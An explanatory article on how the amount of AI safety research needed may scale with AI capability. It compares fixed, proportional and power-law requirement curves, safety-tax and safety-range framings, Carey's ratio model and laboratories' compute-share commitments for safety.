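# How the safety work required depends on AI capability: fixed, proportional and faster-growing requirements

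## What does it mean for the safety work required to depend on capability?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) roughly defines a system as aligned with its users or designers if and only if it acts as they intend. Companies, governments and philanthropic funders pay for safety research and want to know what more of it would achieve. The answer depends on the number of researchers, the money available and the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. It also depends on how the amount of safety work required changes as AI becomes more capable, but analysts often don't state their view on this.

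Two analysts can agree on the budget and on today's risk and still disagree widely about the value of another researcher. One thinks that researchers can find an alignment method that works on every later system, so each year of research brings the field closer to a permanent solution. The other thinks that each more powerful generation of systems fails in ways that the old methods do not cover, so a year of research may secure only that year's systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the second view some support by stressing that AI risks are not one-shot, since a catastrophe could come long after the first artificial general intelligence, meaning a system at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

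### Capability, effort and the requirement curve

The capability level, C, is how powerful the most advanced AI systems are. Analysts measure it either by what the systems can do or by the effort developers have put into making them capable. Safety effort, S, is the cumulative, quality-adjusted work on making AI safe, in researcher-years, dollars or compute (computing power). Old findings therefore still count, and a year of good work counts for more than a year spent on a dead end. The requirement curve, R(C), gives the safety effort needed to avoid catastrophe at capability level C, so the outcome is good if S is at least R(C).

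One simple family of curves covers much of the ground:

R(C) = R1 × C^q

Here R1 is the requirement at C = 1, which can represent today's systems, and q is the growth exponent. Each doubling of capability multiplies the requirement by 2^q. In an invented example, R1 is 1,000 researcher-years and capability rises tenfold. The requirement stays at 1,000 researcher-years if q is zero, but rises to 10,000 if q is one and 100,000 if q is two. Analysts who assume q is zero and analysts who assume it is two therefore agree about present systems but differ by a factor of 100 about the later ones. Evidence from a single capability level can determine R1 but not q.

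The marginal value of safety research is the fall in the probability of catastrophe from one more unit of safety effort. If everyone knew R(C) exactly, that value would be zero almost everywhere, since extra work changes nothing when the field is already past the requirement or still far short of it. Uncertainty about the requirement spreads the value over a range of effort levels. Let F(S) be the probability that the requirement at a given capability level is no greater than S, the amount of safety work done. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − F(S), and the marginal value is the slope of F at S, or roughly the probability that the next unit of work is the one that meets the requirement. A log-uniform belief, which gives equal probability to each doubling within a stated range, is a convenient way to express deep ignorance about the requirement. For a range of 1,000 to 16,000 researcher-years,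 it puts a quarter of the probability on each of the four doublings.

This definition holds capability fixed, but some safety projects also make AI more capable as a side effect, which is called a capability spillover. If q is above zero, the spillover raises the amount of safety work required, so the project's net benefit is smaller than its marginal value.

### Safety tax functions

The curve builds directly on Owen Cotton-Barratt's post *Safety tax functions* (2024), which tries to reconcile two ways of talking about safety work. People speak of "finding a solution to the alignment problem", after which investment in safety can stop. They also speak of paying a safety tax, meaning safety spending as a share of capability spending, and seem to expect to pay it forever.

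Cotton-Barratt first separates once-and-done problems from ongoing ones. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of lossy signals, and fire-resistant materials work even in buildings far larger than their inventors had in mind. After someone finds such a solution, applying it costs little compared with the technology as a whole. Computer security is an ongoing problem because advances in the underlying infrastructure keep opening new routes of attack. On a graph of required safety against capability, the curve levels off for a once-and-done problem but keeps climbing for an ongoing one.

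Hardly any real problem fits either case exactly, and these examples don't either. Error-correcting codes always reduce efficiency slightly, and many individual security holes can be fixed completely, although new ones keep appearing. *Safety tax functions* therefore treats the two as special cases of a wider class of curves. The useful question is then what shape the curve has over the range of capability that matters.

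To draw the curve one needs scales. Cotton-Barratt suggests measuring both axes by inputs: a capability level is whatever one would expect a given amount of capability work to achieve, and likewise for safety. Both axes then carry the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months, and the ratio between them means something. A constant safety tax t is the line S = t × C. Because investment can differ by orders of magnitude between one era of a technology and another, he then moves to logarithmic axes, where the line becomes

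log S = log t + log C

Every constant tax is now a 45-degree diagonal, and a higher tax shifts the diagonal upwards. If the requirement stays below the 10% diagonal throughout, spending a tenth as much on safety as on capability is enough. Power-law requirements are also straight lines on these axes, with slope q, because log R = log R1 + q × log C. A flat line is a fixed requirement, a 45-degree line is a proportional one, and a steeper line is one that eventually outgrows every constant tax.

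Cotton-Barratt's last version of the graph puts the safety tax, the ratio of safety to capability investment, on the vertical axis. The peak is the highest ratio the technology ever requires. The asymptote is the ratio that remains at technological maturity, when there is nothing general left to discover about making the technology more powerful or safer. He expects most technologies to peak before that point. The height of the peak probably matters most for whether the world can coordinate to meet the requirement. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to meet, whereas a requirement of a thousand times capability investment would take very serious coordination. A sudden peak is harder to meet than a gradual one, particularly if capability arrives in jumps, because just after a jump nearly all additional work may have to go into safety for a while.

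Cotton-Barratt acknowledges in a footnote that counting cumulative inputs lumps together the research that finds a safety method and the cost of applying the method each time. He accepts this because the two are probably linked in practice. But *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, specialised agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which would keep running costs low however much the research behind the agents had cost.

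Safety is also a matter of degree, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve with contours, each showing the investment needed to keep risk within a given tolerance. The contours lie close together when engineers understand a problem well and extra safety is mostly redundancy against accidents. They lie far apart when the problem's difficulty is unknown, as may be true of AI safety, and the gaps may narrow as evidence comes in or stay wide if none does. Adding safety effort at a fixed capability level means moving straight up the graph, and the marginal value of that effort is the rate at which it crosses contours. Extra work is therefore extremely valuable within a narrow band and nearly worthless outside it when the contours are close together, but moderately valuable over a wide range when they are spread out.

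### The safety range

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes the same relation, starting from capability. He compares two levels of capability for each AI developer. The capability frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed so far, and the safety range extends to the most powerful system it can build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the safety range.

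Carlsmith's safety range is the requirement curve read in the other direction. The curve starts from a capability level and gives the safety effort it calls for; the safety range starts from the safety effort already made and gives the highest capability level it covers. For the power law with q above zero, the condition S ≥ R1 × C^q rearranges to

C ≤ (S / R1)^(1/q)

If R1 is 1,000 researcher-years and 9,000 have already been done (invented figures again), the safety range reaches C = 9 when q is one but only C = 3 when q is two. When q is zero, the range is empty until 1,000 researcher-years have been done, and then it covers every level of capability.

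Carlsmith names three things a civilisation can do about its position. Safety progress extends the safety range, which corresponds to raising S. Capability restraint holds the frontier back, which corresponds to limiting C. Risk evaluation tracks where the frontier and the range lie, which reduces uncertainty about R. He adds that the picture works for any fixed safety standard, such as a given probability of failure, so each of Cotton-Barratt's contours has its own safety range. Someone who thinks AI development is safe by default might draw no limit to the range.

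The inversion also shows that the rule that the outcome is good whenever S is at least R(C) is idealised, because it assumes that everyone at the frontier applies the safety work that exists. Carlsmith points out that a developer that can build a system safely may still choose an unsafe way of building it. Developers also have different frontiers and ranges.

### Why the units matter

A growth exponent means little unless we know how capability and the safety work required are each measured. Suppose that over some period a company's compute grows a hundredfold, while its cumulative researcher-years on capability grow tenfold. If the safety work required also grows a hundredfold, it is proportional to capability measured in compute, so the exponent q is 1. If capability is measured in researcher-years instead, q is 2, since 10^2 = 100, even though the difficulty of alignment is the same.

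The relationship also depends on how effort is measured. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. The formula describes capability research. If safety research follows it too, doubling progress takes twice as much labour when compute also doubles, but 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as much when the compute available to safety researchers stays fixed. With compute fixed, a requirement that grows in proportion to capability when measured in research progress grows as capability to the power of about 1.8 when measured in researcher-years. The labour required therefore rises faster for a funder who can only hire people than for a laboratory that can also give its safety teams more compute.

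Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is a poor measure of capability, despite the appeal of using a single physical quantity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports his explanation that algorithms have improved so fast that training compute no longer indicates capability well. Kaplan was answering a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, that laboratories set limits on pretraining loss and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches agreed milestones. Pretraining loss shows how well a raw model predicts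 text, and lower is better. Pachocki's plan is in effect a requirement curve, with loss as the measure of capability and milestones as the measure of safety.

If the safety work required depends on capability, a curve plotting it against training compute applies only at a particular date, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls quickly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites earlier work in which that compute fell about threefold a year, and estimates that it fell 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. Suppose the safety work required is proportional to capability, measured by the compute needed to reach it at some fixed date. Even at the slower rate, the work required for a training run of constant size would then triple every year.

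Pretraining loss is only a somewhat better measure of capability. According to Kaplan's figures, reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reached a lower loss than its o3 model but scored lower, at 137 against 149. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that can greatly increase capability without changing the loss.

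That leaves measures of what systems can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, builds a common capability scale without assuming how capability grows with time or compute, which a neutral horizontal axis requires. But such a scale has no natural zero. Frontier progress is about 0.6 units a year on Epoch AI's *capabilities index*, while models score well over a hundred on Anthropic's version. "Twice as capable" and "proportional to capability" therefore have no fixed meaning. An analyst has to decide how many points count as a doubling, and that decision sets q.

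Measuring both axes by inputs avoids this difficulty, which is a good reason to follow Cotton-Barratt when deciding how to divide a budget. But it requires sorting activities into safety work and capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, conclude that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect test of which activities improve capability, and prefer to count doubtful cases as capability work. If a laboratory uses 5 units of compute on clear safety work, 70 on clear capability work and 25 on something in between, counting the doubtful work as capability rather than safety lowers its safety tax from about 43% to about 5%.

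A requirement that stays the same at every capability level is fixed whether we measure capability by compute, loss or benchmark scores, and a sudden jump is still a jump. But whether a requirement grows in proportion to capability or faster can depend on the measure, so anyone who claims that safety work must outpace capability needs to give a unit for each.

### Five assumptions

Three of the main candidates are power laws, and values of q between zero and one give intermediate cases. The fourth is a step requirement, which stays flat within a capability tier and jumps when AI reaches the next. This is one way to model a concern of Cotton-Barratt's, who doubts whether smooth curves are always appropriate and notes that some safety work may only become possible after AI reaches a certain level. The fifth replaces the threshold with a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of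 time given that none has happened yet.

| Assumption | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | R(C) = R1 (q = 0) | One body of work is enough for every capability level |
| Proportional | R(C) = R1 × C (q = 1) | Doubling capability doubles the work needed |
| Faster-growing | R(C) = R1 × C^q, with q > 1 | Doubling capability more than doubles the work needed |
| Stepped | R(C) = Rk within tier k, with Rk rising from tier to tier | Each new tier calls for a further block of work |
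| Lag-dependent | Hazard rate h(C, S), rising with C and falling with S | The further safety trails capability, the greater the danger in each year |

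## What if alignment takes a fixed amount of work?

If the safety work required is the same at every capability level, the analyst only has to estimate one threshold. Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) showed how to reason about such a threshold, and some published cost-effectiveness models of AI safety still use a similar one.

### The threshold model

Cotton-Barratt gives each problem a difficulty, D. Spending D resources on a problem solves it completely, and spending any less, even 99% of D, achieves nothing. He has in mind one-off problems, such as settling a mathematical conjecture or writing down a concrete description of human values. Solving such a problem may take enormous effort the first time, but solving it again is trivial, so there is no set of similar tasks from which to estimate the effort needed. By contrast, anyone who has proofread a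 few hundred pages can say roughly how long a book will take. Splitting a one-off problem into parts doesn't make the estimate much easier, because one part may contain nearly all the difficulty, and progress on the others is then little guide to the whole.

A single fixed D is a simplification, since some resources are better than others and researchers can be lucky. Nobody knows D in advance, and this uncertainty matters more than differences in resources or luck because it makes the chance of success rise gradually with effort.

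### What ignorance implies

Someone with no idea of the scale of D should hold a belief that keeps its form when the units change, say from researcher-years to researcher-days. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, sets out the argument for durations, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes. If w(D) is the probability density, rescaling by any constant k requires

w(kD) = w(D) / k

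and only a density proportional to 1/D satisfies this for every k. This is the log-uniform belief. But its total over all positive numbers is infinite, so it becomes a proper probability distribution only when someone sets a lower and an upper limit.

Another way out is a steeper power law, with density proportional to 1/D^(1+α). Suppose researchers have already spent z resources without success. That rules out every value of D below z, and the rest of the belief keeps its shape and scales up until it totals one. The result is a Pareto distribution:

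P(D > S, given D > z) = (z / S)^α

A smaller shape parameter α gives the distribution a heavier tail, so very hard problems are more likely. After z units of work without success, the next unit succeeds with probability α/z, so a field that has worked twice as long is half as likely to succeed with its next unit. Doubling the total effort succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−α), which is one half if α is 1 and about 10% if α is 0.15. Ignorance of a problem's difficulty does not by itself determine α. Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating it from a very broad class of solved problems.

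He took the Pareto model from Fallenstein and Mennen's *Predicting AGI* (2013), which applied it to AI itself to predict when researchers would have a clear idea of how much progress remained before artificial general intelligence. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) quotes a passage comparing this point to an aircraft starting to taxi to the runway, as opposed to taking off. One of Fallenstein and Mennen's three justifications for the model extends Laplace's rule of succession. If success comes at a constant but unknown rate, each further year of failure makes low rates more credible, so the estimated chance of success per year keeps falling.

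Scale-free beliefs can be badly wrong when a scale is known. Caves applies the α = 1 version to a woman on her 50th birthday and gets a one-in-three chance that she lives past 150. Alignment has no equivalent of a normal human lifespan, but researchers still know something about it. For example, a Pareto belief implies a real chance of success at any minute, and they may be able to see that they are not that close. The Pareto belief also implies that a solution certainly exists. If the probability of that is only p, every chance of success calculated from the model must be multiplied by p.

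Failed effort can also be less informative than the model assumes. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who spends resources thinking up new approaches and divides effort among them, without knowing which approaches are valid or whether the problem is easy or hard. The best policy involves returning to abandoned approaches, which never happens when the researcher knows the difficulty. If the same few approaches keep failing for long enough, the researcher concludes that all of them are flawed, and their estimate of the problem's difficulty gradually returns to its starting point. Ten thousand researcher-years of failed work on one mistaken idea would not show that alignment requires more than ten thousand researcher-years.

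### Logarithmic returns, step by step

Beliefs about D draw on too much varied evidence to write down exactly, so Cotton-Barratt uses a simple approximation. If someone does not know even the order of magnitude of D, their probability distribution for it must be broad on a logarithmic scale. The distribution is probably also smooth, so it is roughly flat over any short range. He therefore treats D as log-uniformly distributed between a, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, and b, the most that could plausibly be necessary.

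The integral of 1/D from a to b is ln(b/a), so dividing by that makes the probabilities total one:

density of D = 1 / (D × ln(b/a))

Adding up the density from a to S gives the chance that S is enough:

P(success) = ln(S/a) / ln(b/a)

The slope of this curve is the marginal value of safety effort:

marginal value = 1 / (S × ln(b/a))

Suppose a is 1 unit of work, b is 1,000, and the field will do 10 units by the time it needs the answer. The chance of success is ln 10 / ln 1,000, or one third. Each doubling of effort adds ln 2 / ln 1,000, or about 10 percentage points, anywhere in the range. An eleventh unit adds about 1.4 points.

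| Work done (units) | Chance of success | Gain from one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 43% | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 67% | 0.14 points |
| 500 | 90% | 0.03 points |

These figures apply before any work starts. A field that has already spent 10 units without finding a solution, and would have recognised one, can rule out every D below 10. That raises the lower limit to 10, so the next unit has a chance of 1 / (10 × ln 100), or about 2.2%, of solving alignment. A funder who knows alignment is still unsolved should use this higher figure.

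The value of the next unit of work depends only weakly on the width of the range. Raising b from 1,000 to 1,000,000 makes the hardest case a thousand times harder but only halves that value. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for the kind of ignorance he means is that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability. The example with b = 1,000 narrowly fails because each factor of ten holds a third of the probability. A log-uniform belief must span a factor of a little over 2,000 to pass. Beliefs about the difficulty of alignment may well be wider than that. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) sorts possible answers into classes that include "P vs NP", after the computer science problem, and "Shades of Impossible".

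The approximation fails near a known limit on D. If a solution needs 1,000 units of routine testing on top of a discovery of unknown difficulty, D cannot be below 1,000, and much of the probability may lie just above it. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000 units, D cannot be above 100,000, and the probability has a spike at that value.

Alignment may also be a collection of separate problems with no single threshold. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that returns would still be roughly logarithmic, provided that the difficulties span several orders of magnitude, harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and no one discovery is far more valuable than the rest. Each tenfold band of difficulty then contains a similar number of problems and yields a similar total benefit, but takes ten times as much effort to clear as the band below. The result holds even if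 researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. In one of his simulations, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last, the marginal return fell to about a quarter of its initial value as total effort rose from 200 to 1,000. With exactly logarithmic returns, it would have fallen to a fifth.

### How much can tractability vary?

Logarithmic returns also limit how much two problems can differ in tractability, the share of a problem that doubling the resources should solve. Thomas Kwa argues this in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022). He is responding to people who set aside a much larger problem because it might be 100 times less tractable.

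Kwa's baseline is a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, for the same 10%. Kwa thinks that much of an increase would give humanity a far better than 10% chance even of starting a Mars colony or solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics when he wrote. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved with a single doubling, and important problems that easy rarely stay neglected. Most problems people seriously consider should therefore be within a factor of ten of the baseline.

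In the threshold model, tractability is ln 2 / ln(b/a), or one divided by the number of doublings in the range from a to b. Kwa's baseline corresponds to ten doublings, or a range of about 1 to 1,000. His upper extreme corresponds to one doubling, and his lower extreme to 100 doublings, or about 30 orders of magnitude. Hardly anyone could be that uncertain about how much research is needed. An analyst who rates alignment as 1,000 times less tractable than other problems must therefore have another reason, such as a belief that it is probably impossible. This limit on tractability applies to each doubling, though, so one more researcher still adds far less to a field of 10,000 than to a field of 100.

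Kwa lists cases where his argument fails. Some problems cannot be solved even in theory. Others, such as teleportation, may be solvable, but nobody knows which part of physics to study first. One commenter pointed out that Rob Bensinger of MIRI had similarly described alignment as lacking a promising angle on the core problem. Returns may also be far from logarithmic. Clearing a pile of rubbish, for example, takes about the same effort per load from start to finish. The *ITN framework* page on the Effective Altruism Forum, which describes how to compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, recommends a different framework when returns are constant or increasing. Cotton-Barratt, replying to Kwa, called logarithmic returns essentially an ignorance prior, to be abandoned when the structure of a problem is clear. Going from $1 million to $2 million would not have delivered a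 COVID vaccine to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion could make a real difference.

### What follows when capability drops out

Neither the chance of success nor the marginal value of work depends on C. A year of good work in 2015 moves the field as far towards D as a year of good work in 2035, however powerful AI becomes in between, so early work keeps its value. Research spending can also stop once the problem is solved, as with the once-and-done problems in *Safety tax functions*.

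Capability still matters because it sets the deadline. Faster AI progress doesn't change D, but it reduces the amount of safety work that people finish before they need it. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses the 1/S rule to compare safety work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at arrival 20 to 70 years away. In rough estimates by researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the medians were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that the late scenario would receive ten times as much work in total, and that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario. Together, these make an extra unit of work aimed at early arrival about three times as valuable as one aimed at late arrival (0.22 × 10 × 1.5). But estimates of the total-work ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and the low end would reverse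 the answer. A second model, in which today's work attracts more work later, favoured the late scenario by about half.

The factor of 1.5 departs from the pure threshold model. It reflects what Cotton-Barratt calls nearsightedness, people's tendency to have a better idea of what will be useful soon than in decades. Some early work counts for less because it was poorly targeted, even if D never changes.

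### Would a solution transfer to stronger systems?

The fixed model is right if someone can find a general solution, meaning a method that works regardless of how capable the system is. Error-correcting codes are general in a similar way, since they work regardless of the message's content. Human effort might also be fixed if researchers could align one system well enough to trust it to align its successors, although the AI systems' own safety work could keep growing.

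The main objection is that researchers can test a method only on the systems they have. A method that relies on people checking an AI's answers may work until the answers are too hard to check. *Safety tax functions* also allows that a change in how developers build AI could make earlier safety investment less relevant. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, considers most current language models pretty well aligned, but his 2025 essay is titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Those views are consistent only if success with today's models does not settle the matter for later ones.

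The threshold model can accommodate part of this objection. If D is the work needed to find a method that works on strong systems, then a method that works only on weak ones has not reached D, and the formulas still hold. But a field can justify stopping only if it can recognise success, and tests on weak systems can't show whether a method will also work on strong ones. Suppose, again for illustration, that D is instead the work needed to find a method that passes today's tests, and that such a method has a 50% chance of working on strong systems. With 10 units of work, the chance of real success falls from one third to one sixth, and the next unit adds 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.4. If the field stops as soon as a method passes, its chance of real success can never exceed 50%, however much work it is prepared to do.

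The assumption is easier to defend if the amount of work only has to stay fixed over the range of capability that a solution is meant to cover. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* treats that range as part of the definition of a solution, and does not require confidence that techniques would scale to the most intelligent AI physically possible. The weaker assumption holds if a method found on the weakest systems in the range works on the strongest without further research.

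## What if the work required is proportional to capability?

If the work required is proportional to capability, safety work must continue for as long as AI keeps improving, and the ratio of safety work to capability work determines the outcome. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, built a simple model on this assumption to work out when safety researchers should worry that their own work speeds up AI.

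### Carey's ratio model

Carey assigns each researcher two numbers, for the resources they contribute to safety and to capability. Summing over all researchers gives total safety investment, s, and total capability investment, c. The outcome is good if

s > c/k

for some constant k, and bad otherwise. This is the power-law requirement with q = 1 and R1 = 1/k, and investment is the unit on both axes. If k is 20, the world needs one unit of safety work for every 20 of capability work, a safety tax of 5%.

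Carey justifies this by saying that both kinds of research have diminishing returns. Someone might have log-uniform beliefs about how much capability investment it takes to reach artificial general intelligence and how much safety investment it takes for that to go well. Each doubling of c then brings the danger closer by a fixed amount, and each doubling of s does the same for a solution. If a doubling on one side exactly offsets a doubling on the other, only the ratio s/c matters.

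But the two doublings need not offset each other. Suppose safety progress is a × ln(s), while the progress required rises as b × ln(c). Safety then keeps up only if s grows in proportion to c^(b/a), so q is b/a. These diminishing returns support a power law, but q is one only if a and b are equal, as Carey assumes.

### The break-even rule

A project that adds Δs to safety and Δc to capability changes the world's ratio from s/c to (s + Δs)/(c + Δc). Multiplying out shows that the new ratio is higher exactly when

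Δs/Δc > s/c

A project therefore helps if its ratio of safety work to capability is higher than the rest of the world's. The break-even ratio is different if the work required grows as another power of capability.

Carey's example is a project that is half safety and half capability in a world that devotes 3% of its effort to safety. If the world has done 3 units of safety work and 97 of capability work, and the project adds half a unit of each, the ratio of safety to capability work rises from 3.1% to 3.6%. The added capability work cancels less than 4% of the benefit of the added safety work. Defenders of training programmes for safety researchers use similar arithmetic. If a field has 1,000 safety and 10,000 capability researchers, and a programme sends 500 more people into each, the number of capability researchers per safety researcher falls from ten to seven.

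Carey concludes that the typical safety researcher should worry less about avoiding capability work and more about how much they contribute to safety. He makes exceptions for work that could have an unusually large effect on capability, such as research on self-improving systems outside current approaches or forecasting research that reveals what drives AI progress.

The spillover matters more as safety's share of total effort grows. In a world that devotes 30% of its effort to safety, a small project split evenly between safety and capability loses about 43% of its benefit to spillover.

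### A stricter test for individual papers

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) also use a safety-capabilities ratio in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, but to judge individual pieces of research. A method can improve a safety metric simply by making the model more capable. For example, more accurate image classifiers tend to be better at detecting anomalies (inputs unlike their training data). A method that improves anomaly detection only by raising accuracy makes the model no safer than ordinary progress would.

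Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommend measuring how much a method improves a safety metric and how much it improves a correlate of general capability, such as accuracy on the ImageNet image benchmark. The best safety research improves the first and leaves the second almost unchanged. Training a language model on user preferences tends to fail this test, because users prefer smarter models. Making models more truthful by making them more accurate tends to fail it too, so they suggest working on honesty and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) instead. Some critics reply that honesty research also has large spillovers into capability, since confident false statements keep companies from using AI in many products.

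This is only loosely a ratio, since it has no threshold like k, and anomaly detection and accuracy have no common unit. It is also a stricter standard than Carey's. His half-and-half project easily passes his own rule, but Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer it without the capability half. Both arguments start from the fact that most AI research already goes into capability. Carey concludes that a little more does hardly any harm, while Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that safety researchers can leave capability to others, even when they will later need more capable systems to study.

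### What a constant share achieves

In Carey's model, the chance of success is the probability that the required safety tax, 1/k, is no higher than the actual tax, t = s/c. With a log-uniform belief that the required tax lies between a and b,

P(success) = ln(t/a) / ln(b/a)

Capability doesn't appear in the formula, so a constant share of effort gives the same chance of success at every capability level. Since k is a single unknown number, a share that is large enough for one generation of systems is large enough for all of them, so the risk doesn't build up from one generation to the next.

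Suppose that a is 0.1% and b is 100%. A world that devotes 3% of its effort to safety has a 50% chance of success, whether capability stays at today's level or rises a hundredfold. If capability investment instead grows tenfold while safety investment stays the same, the chance falls to 16%.

Keeping safety's share of spending constant can require very fast growth. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its safety teams would need four times as much compute spending each year to keep their share. At that rate, three quarters of everything the company has ever spent on compute was spent in the latest year, so earlier safety spending soon becomes a small part of the total. A company growing this fast can also make up for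 past neglect quickly. If it raised safety's share of compute spending from 3% to 20%, safety's share of its cumulative spending would reach almost 16% within a year.

However, a constant share may not be the best way to use a given amount of resources. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers during 18 months of rapid progress. The rate of safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the amount, much as in a proportional model. The scenario starts with a 5% safety share and a 75% probability of catastrophe. Raising the share to a constant 14.8% by taking compute from customers lowers that probability to 58%. A plan with the same loss to customers lowers it to 51% by starting with more than a third of compute in safety and returning to 5%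 halfway through the rise in capability. Early work helps more because Gan assumes that safety knowledge stays fully useful for stronger models, so it protects against all the later danger.

Gan also asks how much a regulator loses by committing to constant shares before knowing how safety research works. In ten cases without spillover, where safety work does not advance capability, the loss is at most 0.28 percentage points of risk compared with the best constant shares tested. When spillover is possible, the loss can reach 5.9 points, even with a modest budget and customers able to use all the compute that capability research eventually frees. Spillover brings better models sooner, so customers lose less from a large safety share, and a regulator who knew about it would have chosen a larger share.

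### Commitments stated as shares

Several proposals and promises would set aside a share of resources, often compute, for safety. One attraction of using a share of compute is that outsiders may be able to check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

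The best-known promise came from OpenAI in July 2023, when it pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to its new Superalignment team, which was set up to find ways of controlling AI far more intelligent than people. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, it never received close to that much. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. One of these people said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of compute, on the oldest hardware.

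Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, it would not have met a proportional requirement for long. It pledged a share of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, which is a fixed amount. If a company's compute triples every year, which is roughly how fast OpenAI's compute spending is growing (You), 20% of the first year's compute is less than 1% of the fourth year's.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to devote a continuing share of their AI research and development budgets, at least a third, to safety and ethical use. It also cited estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. The paper based its case for a third on the scale of the risks and how little work the field had done, not on an estimate of k.

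The one laboratory with a recent published figure devotes much less than that to safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure covers a single week, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company would expect its numbers to shift if laboratories coordinated to slow down. The figure also excludes compute used for anything other than research and development. If research takes 60% of all compute, an estimate that Gan cites for Anthropic in 2025, safety work takes less than 4% of the total.

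The table applies the invented belief from above to these shares, treating each as a lasting share of all safety and capability effort.

| Safety's share | Safety tax | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (Carey's example) | 3.1% | 50% |
| 6% (Anthropic, one week in July 2026) | 6.4% | 60% |
| 20% (OpenAI's pledge, if it had been a lasting share) | 25% | 80% |
| One third (Bengio and colleagues) | 50% | 90% |

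The cost of running safety measures could add substantially to these taxes. Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. Cotton-Barratt's safety tax would include that cost, but a commitment to fund safety research would not.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to publish how they use their compute. Like Westover and Sheffield, they would count mixed work as capability work, which is a sensible precaution for checking whether a company has slowed down. But Carey's half-and-half project would then count entirely as capability work, so the reported safety share would fall even though, by his rule, the project makes the world safer.

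### Objections to the ratio

Critics of Carey's model doubt that safety and capability are in a symmetric race. Even with a hundred safety researchers for every capability researcher, they argue, 100 capability researchers could cause a catastrophe before 10,000 safety researchers found a workable plan. The model can accommodate this if the required ratio is above 100, but a more natural reading is that some safety work is necessary however small the capability effort is. The requirement would then be

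R(C) = R0 + R1 × C

Suppose R0 is 20,000 researcher-years and R1 is 0.05. After one year, the 10,000 safety researchers have done only half of the fixed part, so they fall short even though they outnumber capability researchers 100 to 1. A later world with a million researcher-years of capability work needs 70,000 of safety work, a ratio of 7%. With this curve, a constant share of safety work is least adequate at the start and becomes more adequate as capability grows. Some research also takes calendar time that extra people can't replace, which a ratio of cumulative effort doesn't measure.

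Another objection is that a project can do less harm than average and still do harm. If the required safety tax is 50%, a world made up only of projects whose work is 10% safety fails. Carey's rule compares the world with and without one project, so under that rule such a project improves a world where 3% of the work is safety. But the improvement has value only if the required tax might be low enough for the world to reach.

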